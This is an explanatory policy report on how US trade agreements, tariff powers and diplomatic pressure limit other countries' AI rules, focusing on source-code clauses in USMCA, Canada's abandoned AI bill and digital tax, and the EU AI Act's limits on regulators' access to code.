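# Trade negotiations as a channel for shaping other countries' AI rules

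## How trade talks reach another country's AI rules

Countries regulate artificial intelligence through their own laws, but they also bargain with one another over what those laws may contain. They bargain through trade agreements, which have long limited what a government can require of foreign companies, and through tariffs and diplomatic pressure. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, uses all of these. Since 2025 it has concluded binding trade deals with ten partners, imposed tariffs on dozens of countries and publicly objected to foreign rules it considers unfair to American technology companies. A country that wants to test AI models before release, or inspect their code, may therefore find that it has already promised a trade partner not to, or that going ahead would cost its exporters money.

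The United States announced the newest of the ten deals, with Jordan, on 21 July 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Signs Trade Agreement with Jordan*. It is an agreement on reciprocal trade, a binding bilateral deal in which the partner accepts obligations in return for a set tariff rate. CCIA, a lobby group for US technology companies, compares all ten texts in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). Article 2.2 of the Jordan agreement requires Jordan to admit US goods that meet US or international standards "without additional conformity assessment requirements". Conformity assessment is the testing or certification that shows a product meets a country's rules.

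Suppose Jordan later decided that every AI-controlled hospital scanner or delivery robot must pass a safety test in a Jordanian laboratory before sale. The US government could complain that Jordan had agreed to give up extra requirements like this. Jordan has also agreed to make it easier for US goods to enter using American compliance procedures where US rules require no outside test. But the article covers only goods. A chatbot that Jordanians use over the internet is a service, so other articles apply to it.

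Article 2.2 does not mention AI, which is typical. In Inter Press Service's *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements*, three authors from the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific counted 16 trade agreements with AI provisions as of January 2025. About 2.5% of trade agreements worldwide mentioned AI. These provisions mostly promise cooperation and encourage common principles, and the authors judged them limited in scope and enforceability. The clauses with more force are general ones about goods, data and software, which cover AI because AI products consist of those things.

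Trade talks can affect four kinds of AI rule. Data rules govern where companies may store data and whether they may send it abroad. Copyright rules govern whether developers may train AI on protected works without permission; a rule that allows this is called a training exception. Source-code rules govern when a regulator may inspect the code in a company's software. Safety-testing rules require AI systems to be tested for dangerous abilities or behaviour, sometimes before release.

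### Treaty clauses, framework deals and threats

A binding clause like Jordan's applies between governments, so an American company that objects to a Jordanian test has to persuade the US government to take up the complaint. Many older trade agreements would then send the dispute to a panel of arbitrators. The enforcement articles that CCIA reproduces from the ten new agreements don't provide for a panel. Instead, a government that believes its partner has broken a promise consults the partner "when practicable" and then acts under its own law. Both sides usually have this right, but it gives much more leverage to the side with the larger market.

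Treaty clauses take effect slowly because each of the ten agreements requires both governments to finish their domestic procedures and notify each other first, and some add a further wait of up to 90 days. Once in effect, a clause also binds later governments, including ones that had no AI policy in mind when their predecessors signed. A country that breaks the clause risks losing its negotiated tariff rate. Under Bangladesh's agreement, for example, the United States may restore the higher rate from a presidential order of April 2025 if consultations fail. Even a country that complies is not fully protected, since most of the agreements leave each party free to impose new tariffs against "unfair trade practices".

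A framework deal is a joint statement or political commitment that guides later talks but is not a binding trade agreement. The United States has such deals with the European Union, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Korean deal includes a commitment that US companies will not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in laws on digital services. CCIA treats this as a political commitment rather than an enforceable obligation. No tribunal could hold Korea to it. But officials can conclude such a deal quickly, and a side that is disappointed can withdraw what it offered, often a lower tariff.

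A government can't easily estimate in advance what it would lose by defying a trading partner. In July 2026 the European Commission announced a fine of nearly $1 billion on Google. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, whose office (USTR) negotiates US trade deals and investigates foreign practices, replied in *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that the EU's recent actions put transatlantic trade stability at "real risk". He did not say which benefit the EU would lose, or when.

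A government can threaten trade penalties without any agreement. In December 2025 USTR warned that it would use "every tool at its disposal" against EU regulation of American technology companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It also named European companies that had enjoyed free access to the US market, and said that US law permits fees or restrictions on foreign services. The list included the French AI developer Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. A government can make a threat in an afternoon, but carrying it out may take a month or most of a year. The expected cost to the threatened country is the size of the penalty multiplied by an estimate of its likelihood.

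A government can also threaten penalties other than tariffs, such as withdrawing cooperation on research or access to advanced computer chips. The trade analyst Lowe (2026), in *Notes from Washington (and other trade-related irritations)*, points to a US rule of 16 November 2026 that restricts Chinese firms' access to advanced American computing power through data centres abroad. The rule is aimed at China rather than at any country's AI law, but it gives an idea of what Washington could withhold from others.

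In practice these routes overlap. Greer's statement also described the Commission's orders to Google about Android and search as "de facto forced technology transfer". The agreements on reciprocal trade prohibit forced technology transfer, but the EU has not signed such an agreement, so Greer was accusing it of breaking a standard it had never accepted in a binding deal with the United States.

### The trade-law terms

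A trade agreement's digital trade chapter limits how governments may regulate data, software and online services. It typically includes a promise to let data cross borders, a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, and a source-code clause, which bars governments from requiring access to a foreign firm's source code as a condition of selling in the country. The agreements on reciprocal trade cover the same subjects in a few short articles. Most of them also include less conspicuous promises about how rules get made. The partner government agrees to publish draft regulations, accept comments from foreigners as well as its own citizens, and study the regulations' likely effects before adopting them. An American AI company can use those procedures to argue against a rule while it is still a draft.

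Non-discrimination is the duty to treat foreign firms no worse than domestic firms or firms from third countries. A law can breach it openly, by setting harsher terms for foreign firms, or in effect, when the wording is neutral but the burden falls mainly on them. All ten agreements prohibit digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies "in law or in fact", which covers both kinds of breach. The separate promise not to discriminate against US digital services or products lacks those words, so whether effects alone would breach it is open to dispute.

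An AI safety law might place duties only on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Even if the law does not mention nationality, US officials can call it discriminatory in practice when most of the developers it covers are American. The regulating government will answer that it based the law's threshold on risk and that the firms above it happen to be American. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the dispute then depends on whether the threshold tracks the risk.

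World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements also have general exceptions, which let a government keep a rule that would otherwise break its promises if the rule is necessary for an aim such as protecting health or public order. The government must not apply the rule as arbitrary discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade. In a 2005 case about online gambling, the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the United States could ban remote betting to protect public morals, but ruled that it had not met this condition because it had not shown that the ban applied equally to American firms taking bets on horse races. The security exceptions are broader and let a government take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, in circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations.

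A government could try to use either heading to defend a test of whether an AI model helps people build biological weapons. The general exceptions seem the easier fit, provided that domestic developers face the same test. But an exception is most useful when a neutral party hears the case. If the enforcement article lets each side act on its own judgement, the partner can make its case only to the government that is complaining. A country threatened with tariffs outside any agreement has no treaty text to invoke.

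### Which US tariff powers remain

The credibility of a US tariff threat depends partly on American law. In 2025 President Donald Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a law on national emergencies, to impose "reciprocal" tariffs on almost every trading partner and separate tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorize the president to impose tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. The vote was 6–3. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the majority distinguished the power to "regulate" imports, which the act grants, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

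The ruling also affects the treaty clauses. Bangladesh's agreement names the April 2025 order that created the reciprocal tariffs, and the United States would now need a different law to restore the reciprocal tariff rate.

Several other laws are still available. The table draws mainly on *Revival of a Dormant Tariff Authority* (2026), a comparison by the US law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | What must happen first | Limit on the tariff | Position in early December 2026 |
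|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | The president declares a national emergency | None stated | Not available for tariffs since the ruling |
| Section 122 | The president cites a balance-of-payments problem | 15%, for 150 days | Short-lived by design |
| Section 232 | An investigation finds a threat to national security | No fixed rate | In use on steel, cars and other sectors |
| Section 301 | USTR investigates, with public comment, and finds a foreign practice unfair to US commerce | No fixed rate | In use on about 60 partners, with more proposed |
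| Section 338 | The president finds discrimination, then waits at least 30 days | 50%, then an import ban | In use against Canada, with a lawsuit pending |

The United States now uses Section 301 for much of what it used to do under the emergency law. In July 2026 it imposed duties of at least 10% on about 60 trading partners, including the EU (Transport Topics, *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*). The stated ground was forced labour, and Lowe describes these duties as the successors to the emergency tariffs. On 25 November, after an eight-month investigation (Stan 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*), Greer found that the manufacturing practices of 14 economies were unreasonable and burdened US commerce (USTR 2026). The new tariffs are still only proposals, and requests to speak at the hearings are due by 5 January 2027.

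The investigation is about factories, but it could affect AI rules. According to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), the proposed tariff ceiling for Vietnam would fall from 35% to 20% if the country concludes an agreement on reciprocal trade. On the same condition, India's would fall from 25% to 17% and Singapore's from 20% to 10%. All ten existing such agreements contain a source-code clause and a promise not to discriminate against US digital products. If new agreements include the same terms, a government could accept limits on its AI policy to protect its exports of furniture or machinery.

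Washington has also threatened to use Section 301 directly against technology rules. In June, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, set out how the US might investigate the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among the largest online platforms, if talks failed. On 24 July, after the Google fine, Trump announced an investigation of the EU's treatment of American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Neither the fine nor the act is about AI safety.

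Section 338 is faster. It dates from 1930, but apparently no president had used it to impose a tariff before 20 July 2026, when Trump signed three proclamations placing 50% duties on a range of Canadian goods. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites Canada's treatment of American cars, alcohol and dairy products as the grounds. The duties apply even to goods that qualify under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement. They were partly meant to change Canadian policy. In the proclamation on cars, the White House's *Imposing Additional Duties to Offset Canadian Discrimination* (2026), Trump wrote that the duties "may spur Canada to remove the discrimination". They took effect on 19 August. Trump has since revised the list of goods more than once, and the first lawsuit was before the Court of International Trade in late October, according to Newsroom America's *Trump Reshuffles Section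 338 Canada Tariff List* (2026).

It is unclear whether a president could use Section 338 against another country's AI law. The statute's triggers include an unreasonable "regulation," but it compares how a country treats the United States with how it treats other foreign countries. An AI law that treats American and Japanese developers alike does not obviously qualify, even if it is hard on both. However, the statute does not define discrimination and, as Morrison Foerster notes, no court appears to have interpreted it. Until one does, a government drafting an AI law cannot rule out the use of Section 338 against it.

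### Telling influence from coincidence

When a country weakens an AI rule after the United States has complained, four questions help to establish whether the complaint contributed to the change. Did the United States make a documented demand? Did it have credible leverage? Did the rule change afterwards? Would domestic causes explain the change just as well?

The best evidence of a demand is a treaty clause, an official statement or a letter that identifies the rule. An industry wish list is weaker evidence, because governments ignore many of them. It also matters which rule the demand concerns. Greer's complaint about Google is a documented objection to the enforcement of EU competition law, not a demand to change the EU's AI law, although it may well have worried the officials responsible for both.

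US leverage over a country depends on what that country sells to the United States and on the laws in the table. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported that in June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new digital services taxes. He probably could not have imposed it within weeks, because Section 338 tariffs are capped at 50% and Section 122 tariffs at 15%, while Sections 232 and 301 require an investigation first. The threat would have been much more credible a year earlier, when the administration was still setting tariffs under the emergency law. Investigations also do not always lead to tariffs. In October 2026, two Section 232 investigations, on wind turbines and robotics, ended with instructions to negotiate and no new duties.

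Legislators may change the rule by amending its text or postponing its start date, or regulators may leave the text alone and enforce it less. An amendment leaves a public record of drafts and votes, but weaker enforcement may be evident only from the cases that regulators don't bring.

Timing alone proves little about whether trade pressure changed an AI rule. The United States put duties on about 60 partners in July 2026 and proposed more for 14 economies in November, so almost any government that softened an AI rule in the second half of that year did so within a few months of an American trade action, whatever its reasons. Domestic companies were also lobbying against many of the same rules, and some governments had begun to doubt their own drafts. Officials' statements about their motives are only moderately helpful. A minister who gave in to American pressure has reason to credit domestic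 consultation instead, while that pressure may be a welcome excuse for a minister who never liked the rule. American negotiators also like to claim successes. Better evidence would be a draft that changed between two dated meetings, or a similar country that faced no pressure and kept its rule.

Regulatory chill, in which a government weakens, delays or does not propose a rule because it fears a trade dispute or retaliation, is even harder to detect. Governments occasionally admit to it. In 2013 New Zealand announced plans for plain tobacco packaging but said it might delay the law until legal challenges to Australia's version were over. More often it leaves no public record. An official who expects trouble from Washington can drop an AI testing requirement before it reaches a public draft and before anyone in Washington has heard of it. A researcher would then find neither a documented demand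 nor a changed rule, even though fear of retaliation led the official to drop the requirement. The four questions will therefore miss some real influence, and the number of published AI rules that survived American pressure is a poor guide to how many rules governments never wrote because they feared retaliation.

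## Canada and the North American ban on demanding source code

A government's private fear of retaliation is hard to document, but Canada has also publicly agreed to limit its own powers. Under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA, called CUSMA in Canada), it may not demand to see the source code of American or Mexican software, the text programmers write to tell a computer what to do, as a condition of letting companies sell it. The agreement took effect in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and its digital trade chapter does not mention artificial intelligence. But because AI systems include source code, the ban covers part of every American AI system sold in Canada.

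### Where the clause came from

The clause began as a response to some governments making foreign companies reveal their source code before they could do business, a practice associated mainly with China. Most commercial developers keep their source code secret, and the fear was that code shown to an official would end up with a local competitor. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact-finding investigation* notes that USTR treated such demands as part of a wider problem of forced technology transfer in China.

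The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States, Canada and ten other countries signed in February 2016, contained an early version of the ban. Its Article 14.17 barred governments from requiring access to source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software. The ban covered only mass-market software and excluded software used for critical infrastructure. Governments could still make a company change its code to comply with the law. But *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that the article has no exception of its own for regulators that need to read the code. President Trump pulled the United States out in January 2017. The other eleven countries kept the article in their successor agreement, so Canada is bound by it toward Japan and Australia as well.

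The North American negotiators, who signed their agreement in November 2018, mostly broadened the clause. They added algorithms and dropped the two limits in the Pacific text, so the new article also protects software written for a single customer and software that runs a power grid. But they added a paragraph that lets regulators obtain code in some circumstances. The Pacific and North American texts then became models for others. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* describes them as the most detailed proposals before the group of WTO members negotiating rules on electronic commerce.

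Regulators have more room under newer agreements, such as the UK–India agreement of 2025 (UK government, *Digital Trade*) and the EU–Singapore agreement (Official Journal of the European Union, *Agreement on digital trade*, 2026).

| | Trans-Pacific Partnership | US–Mexico–Canada | UK–India | EU–Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Not mentioned | Covered if expressed in the source code | Covered if embedded in the source code, but not when described in prose | Not mentioned |
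| What the ban covers | Access as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | The same | Any requirement to give access | Access as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use |
| Who may still demand code | No one, under the article itself | Regulators and courts | Regulators, courts, tribunals and designated testing bodies | Regulators, police, courts and testing bodies |
| For what purpose | None stated | A "specific" investigation, inspection or similar proceeding | Similar proceedings, without the word "specific" | Similar proceedings, before or after sale |

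The UK–India ban is the widest of the four because it applies even when the demand for code is not a condition of sale. Its exceptions are also wide, and a footnote confirms that they cover demands that aim to promote "algorithmic accountability". The EU–Singapore text is the most useful to a safety regulator because it allows access to code before a product goes on sale and lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the aims that can justify a demand. Canada has no such assurance in its agreement with the United States.

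### What Article 19.16 bans and allows

The North American clause is Article 19.16, which the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023) reproduces with the rest of the chapter. It bans governments from requiring "the transfer of, or access to," source code. Access is broader than transfer, since an inspector who reads code on a company's own computer without copying it has still had access to it. The ban applies only to what governments require, so a Canadian bank that buys an AI system can still obtain the code if the seller agrees.

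The article protects software "owned by a person of another Party", which can include a company. Canada could therefore require Cohere, an AI developer based in Toronto, to disclose its source code before releasing a model, but could not require the same of OpenAI. A law that imposed this duty on every developer would breach the article only where it applied to American and Mexican companies. Exempting those companies would avoid the breach, but it would also exempt most of the developers of the strongest models.

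The article bans demands for source code made "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software, or of products that contain it. This plainly covers a rule that a company must show its code or stay out of the market. It is less clear whether it covers a rule backed only by fines. Canada could argue that a company that refuses to comply can pay the fine and keep selling, so disclosure is not a condition of sale. The United States could reply that no serious company can plan to break the law every day it operates, so any legal duty is a condition of doing business. The UK–India wording avoids this dispute by leaving out the condition.

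A second paragraph preserves the power of a regulatory body or court to require a company to keep its code and make it available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The regulator must protect the code against unauthorized disclosure, and a footnote adds that handing it over does not harm its status as a trade secret. Global Affairs Canada's *Canadian Statement on Implementation* (2020), the government's official reading of the agreement, repeats the list of permitted purposes almost word for word but doesn't explain what makes an investigation or examination "specific".

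On a narrow reading, the word "specific" requires one case at a time. A regulator could demand the code of a named product for a stated reason, but could not make every developer file code before release. Jones and colleagues report that US agreements drew criticism for such limits, which left no room for the advance checks that the EU's AI Act requires. On a broader reading, a scheduled examination of one named model before its release could also count as specific, because inspections and examinations, such as those of restaurants, do not normally depend on suspicion. But if a regulator examines every model in the same way, "specific" no longer excludes anything. A regulator is on fairly safe ground if it picks out particular models and records its reasons, but not if it requires a copy of everyone's code.

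The exception also names only "the regulatory body" as a recipient. It does not mention private auditors or university laboratories, whereas both newer texts allow some testing bodies to receive code. A Canadian regulator could hire an outside evaluator and argue that the evaluator acts on its behalf. That would probably be enough, but the article does not address contractors.

Other parts of the agreement provide further exceptions. The chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a federal department that buys an AI system may insist on seeing its code. Jones and colleagues caution that this helps less than it seems to, because a private contractor may perform the public service, or the important model may belong to a supplier several steps away from the company that signed the contract. The general exceptions follow the WTO's, and Jones and colleagues quote a group of legal scholars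 who would reserve them for exceptional, high-risk AI systems. The agreement's security exception, in Article 32.2, is looser than the WTO's because it does not list qualifying circumstances such as war. A demand for the code of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon would have a good chance under that article, but a demand aimed at biased hiring software would not.

These exceptions matter more in the North American agreement than in the agreements on reciprocal trade, because a panel can hear disputes under the North American agreement. But the United States can still use its own tariff laws at the same time, as it did against Canada with Section 338.

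### Whether model weights are source code

An AI model has several parts, and the article fits some of them better than others. Engineers write training code, which shows the model examples and adjusts it. Training produces weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Other code then runs the model, using the weights to compute an answer to a user's question. A developer can also let outsiders send questions to the finished model and receive its answers through an application programming interface (API).

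Training code is source code on any reading. The dispute is mainly over whether model weights are too. The case for excluding them starts from the ordinary meaning of "source code", which Jones and colleagues explain as instructions that a programmer gives a computer. No programmer writes the weights, and nobody can read them as instructions. The reference to algorithms does not clearly bring weights in. The chapter defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem, but Article 19.16 protects only one "expressed in that source code", and any procedures a model has learned are in its weights.

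The opposite reading is possible because the chapter never defines source code. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a panel would then look to the term's ordinary meaning. Computer scientists told Jones and colleagues that their field has no settled definition, and people often call machine-learning models "code" because a computer can execute them. The clause might therefore reasonably extend to models, training data and related components. An American negotiator could also argue that the article's purpose is to protect the commercially valuable part of a program, and that in AI much of that value is in the weights. A competitor with stolen training code would still need an enormous amount of computing power to reproduce the model, but one with stolen weights could start running it almost at once.

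The wording favors the narrower reading. The drafters wrote "source code" rather than "software", and elsewhere in the chapter they used the broader term "computer program". Still, no published panel decision appears to settle the matter, and governments might prefer to settle it themselves. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, kept by ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible outcome of the current talks. ICPA had not found a comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in any published government text.

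Ordinary testing should be the least affected, because an evaluator who asks a model thousands of questions about explosives sees its answers but none of its code. Jones and colleagues worry that, because an API is partly code written for outsiders to use, a broad definition of source code could make even this kind of testing depend on the developer's consent. They recommend that treaties explicitly exclude APIs, though that reading seems strained, since using a program does not reveal its source code.

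More thorough tests raise more difficulty. White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's weights and the values it computes internally as it runs. Jones and colleagues cite research that found such access allows a more rigorous audit than questions and answers alone. The evaluator would also need code to run the model, which makes Article 19.16 relevant again. A developer might reduce the problem by running the tests on its own machines and letting the evaluator study the results without reading the program. A regulator could accept that arrangement for many purposes, although it would depend on the developer to run the agreed model and report everything.

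### The arguments over the clause

Defenders of the clause want to protect companies from a loss that cannot be reversed, since no court order can make a competitor forget source code it has read. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) counts protection from forced disclosure among the chapter's most important commitments. The section on source code in ITIF's *Comments to Global Affairs Canada Regarding a Possible Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) urges Canada to avoid "backdoors", meaning exceptions that could allow forced disclosure again. The clause also bars the United States from demanding a Canadian company's code. And defenders can point out that a regulator with a specific concern about a specific product can still obtain its code.

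Jones and colleagues respond that the clause achieves little of what is claimed for it. The governments that practised forced disclosure have not signed treaties containing the clause. A company usually cannot invoke the treaty itself, but it can sue in its own name under copyright and trade-secret law. They would prefer to remove the clause and strengthen the treaty rules on trade secrets. This is a good argument that the clause is unnecessary, though they may underrate the value of setting a norm. India, for example, was not a party to the Pacific or North American agreements but has now accepted a source-code clause in its deal with Britain.

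The critics' main concern is that regulators may see source code too late to prevent harm. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam and a co-author of the Jones paper, has argued that accountability will suffer if trade law restricts access to source code. Reading the code before a product's release can expose a bad practice before it hurts anyone. If a regulator must first have a specific case, it may learn of the problem only from the people harmed. The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026* raises this concern about Article 19.16, which it says could impede all three North American governments in regulating new AI products. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, says that without disclosure, a regulator must take "the developer's word for it".

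That overstates the choice somewhat, because a regulator can test a model's behaviour without reading its code. But behavioural tests cover only the situations the tester thinks of, and a system may act differently in others. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not settled how much access a good audit needs. They draw the cautious conclusion that a government should not sign away a power before it knows whether it will need it. A defender of the ban can draw the opposite conclusion, since nobody has shown that reading millions of lines of training code would tell a regulator much about how a model behaves.

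### Washington's changes of position

The United States itself accepted part of the critics' case for a time. In October 2023, under President Joe Biden, it withdrew its support at the WTO for proposed rules on source code, data flows, server location and non-discrimination. According to Jones and colleagues, it said such rules could restrict the policy space that governments need to regulate AI and other digital technologies. The WTO talks continued without those proposals, and the text that the negotiators published in July 2024 has no source-code clause.

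New Zealand left the clause out of new agreements for a different reason. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, had found that the Pacific version did not adequately address concerns about biased assumptions in algorithms and training data. Britain, the EU, Japan, Australia and Singapore continued to sign source-code clauses, usually with wider exceptions.

None of this changed Canada's obligations. The Biden administration stopped proposing the clause at the WTO but left Article 19.16 in force. Since 2025, the Trump administration has put source-code clauses into all ten of its agreements on reciprocal trade. Canadian officials can quote the reasoning Washington gave in 2023, which may embarrass an American negotiator but would probably do little to persuade a dispute panel.

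### Canada's AI bill as a test

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was Canada's attempt at a general AI law, and its inspection powers give a good idea of how the article would work in practice. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also covered privacy. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems, a category the 2022 draft left for later regulations to define.

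Companies would have had to keep records describing in general terms how they assessed and reduced the risks of their systems. The responsible minister could have ordered a company to hand over these records without suspecting it of wrongdoing. Such a demand is unlikely to conflict with Article 19.16, because a general description of safety measures is not source code. However, unlike the UK–India text, the North American article does not clearly exclude prose descriptions of algorithms from the ban, so the United States could object if a record were detailed enough for an engineer to rebuild the algorithm from it.

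If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a system could cause harm or biased output, a stronger power would have allowed the minister to require further records. Regulations would have specified what those records had to contain. If they had included code, the minister could have demanded it from, for example, an American company whose hiring software seemed to reject older applicants. That demand would have concerned one system and one stated problem, which fits even the narrow reading of a "specific" examination. Under the bill, the minister would also have had to keep confidential business information secret, as the article requires.

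The audit power is harder to reconcile with Article 19.16. The minister could have ordered a company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor if there were reasonable grounds to believe it had broken the law. An auditor might need to read the code, and the article mentions only the regulatory body as a recipient. The United States could argue that Canada was forcing a company to open its code to a private firm. Canada could reply that the audit was part of an enforcement action and that the company would choose the auditor and negotiate the terms of access. Canada's argument seems stronger, particularly where the order lets the company audit itself. A drafter could have removed the doubt by having the auditor report to the minister under the minister's own confidentiality rules.

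The bill would probably have survived a challenge, largely because its stronger powers applied only when there was some reason for concern about a particular system. It did not require developers to submit code before release. A later law that required this for all frontier models would be much harder to defend without the security exception.

The bill never became law. It was still in committee in the House of Commons on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended all pending government bills. Trudeau's troubles with his own party explain the timing without US pressure. American companies had opposed the bill, and CCIA, which was strongly against it, asked USTR for a "firm response", according to The Wire Report (2025), a Canadian publication on telecoms and media policy. But the bill also had many Canadian critics,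 who objected among other things to how much it left to future regulations.

Canada's plans for a replacement are less definite. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in May 2025, said the following month that the government would emphasize regulation less and the economic benefits of AI more, and would not simply revive the old bill. In 2026 a Wire Report headline described Ottawa as "unsure how to regulate AI chatbots". Solomon's stated preference for lighter rules is enough to explain this caution, though fear of American retaliation may also have contributed.

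### The digital services tax

American pressure is much easier to see in Canada's digital services tax, a 3% levy on certain revenue that large technology companies earn from Canadian users. Canada rescinded the tax in June 2025, days after Trump threatened to suspend trade negotiations, as the law professor Michael Geist recounts. In *Culture Off the Table?*, Geist (2026) links the decision to an earlier post in which he accused the government of giving in after years of dismissing the risk of retaliation.

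The episode meets all four tests for influence. Trump made a public demand about a particular measure, and he had leverage because Canada sends most of its exports to the United States and he could still use the emergency tariff law at the time. The Canadian government abandoned the tax within days. No domestic cause explains why it defended the tax for years and then dropped it in the week of the threat.

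The episode is weaker evidence about AI safety rules. A government can weigh the revenue from a tax against the exports it might lose, but the benefits of an AI inspection law are harder to value in money. A government might defend such a law more stubbornly than a tax, or give it up more easily because fewer voters would notice. The episode does show that an American president could get Canada to change its digital policy without relying on the agreement's dispute process.

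In June 2026 the government also announced plans to undo rulings under the Online Streaming Act that made streaming services contribute to Canadian programming. Geist treats this and the tax as concessions that Canada made before the next round of talks that summer.

### The 2026 review and what follows it

The North American agreement requires its three members to meet after six years and decide whether to extend it. Canada and Mexico had formally indicated beforehand that they wanted to renew it, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). At the meeting on 1 July 2026, the United States declined to renew the agreement "in its current form", according to the law firm White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*. The agreement remains fully in force, including Article 19.16, but the members must now review it every year until they extend it or it expires on 1 July 2036. The next review is due by 1 July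 2027, and if the members agree to an extension by then, the agreement would run until 2043, according to the Canadian news outlet The Logic.

Canada and the United States came close to a separate deal in August. On 18 August, less than two hours before the Section 338 duties on Canadian goods were due to begin, Trump announced a three-day pause and claimed to have an agreement. Greer wrote that it would include "digital trade alignment", a phrase that neither he nor the Canadian government explained. Geist (2026), in *Digital Trade Alignment*, thought it pointed to formal commitments on the services tax and the streaming law. The talks ended late on 21 August, and the duties took effect just after midnight, according to the trade lawyer Appleton (2026), in *They Already Had Almost Everything*.

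Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed the collapse on late American demands on culture, cars and sovereignty, and Appleton writes that in the last hour Washington asked Canada to stop making Netflix show Canadian programmes. Digital alignment does not appear to have been the cause, and Geist infers that the two sides had already broadly agreed on digital policy. If he is right, Canada may have been ready to accept new limits on its digital rules in return for lower tariffs. Neither government has published the draft, so it is unknown whether those limits applied to AI.

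The collapse gave Canadian politicians a reason to take back earlier concessions. *Culture change* (Collins, 2026) reported that Yves-François Blanchet, the leader of the Bloc Québécois, called on Carney to reinstate the services tax and the payments from foreign streaming companies. Washington remains interested in Canada's digital policy. In March, USTR's annual list of foreign trade barriers had for the first time included Canada's plans for a "sovereign cloud", domestic computing facilities for government data. Policy Options noted that the wording closely resembled a submission CCIA had made five months earlier, and it considers such submissions a reliable guide to what USTR will ask for next. In *U.S. won’t drop digital issues in trade talks* (Karadeglija, 2026), Steve Verheul, formerly Canada's chief trade negotiator, said it is difficult to design a digital policy that Washington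 will not call discriminatory, because so many of the largest companies are American.

Verheul thinks Canada would be stronger if it joined with allies with similar interests, and Canada has begun to do so. At a summit in Montreal in late October 2026, Canada and the EU concluded negotiations on a digital trade agreement. In *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*, Geist (2026) reports that officials are still checking the text and will probably not release it for months. Geist expects it to follow the EU's earlier agreements, so it would probably include a source-code clause like Singapore's, which lets a regulator see code before a product goes on sale. But such a clause would govern only what Canada may ask of European companies. A Canadian safety regulator might then be allowed to inspect the code of Mistral's next model before release, but still need a specific case, or an exception,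 to inspect OpenAI's.

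## The EU AI Act's limits on access to source code

The EU has signed source-code clauses too, and one of them appears to have limited what its own regulators may demand under the AI Act. The act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The documented request to restrict access to code came from trade officials in the European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts its laws.

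### The internal documents

Three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Kristina Irion, the Amsterdam legal scholar who co-wrote the Jones paper, warned that the EU's position on source code in trade talks, particularly at the WTO, limited its ability to regulate AI in consumers' interests. She presented a study with this conclusion to members of the European Parliament and the Commission on 26 January 2021, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021).

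In June 2022, Irion asked the Commission's trade department, DG Trade, for five years of documents that discussed digital trade together with source code, trade secrets, algorithms or AI, and especially for any legal assessment of whether the source-code clause was compatible with EU law (*Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs*, 2022). The request was partly successful and is apparently the origin of the documents that the news outlet Euractiv described the following year. Bertuzzi (2023) reported in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* that DG Trade had made several requests about the draft act to the digital policy department. The stated reason for restricting public authorities' and external auditors' access to source code was a digital trade agreement.

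That agreement was most likely the EU's post-Brexit deal with Britain, which took effect in 2021, or its 2019 deal with Japan. Both had a source-code clause when the Commission was drafting the act, whereas the EU concluded its agreements with Singapore and South Korea only in 2024 and 2025. The clause in the British deal bars any demand for source code, whether or not the demand is a condition of sale. Its exception for regulators refers to the safety of users online, so a regulator would have had trouble using it to read a hiring tool's code.

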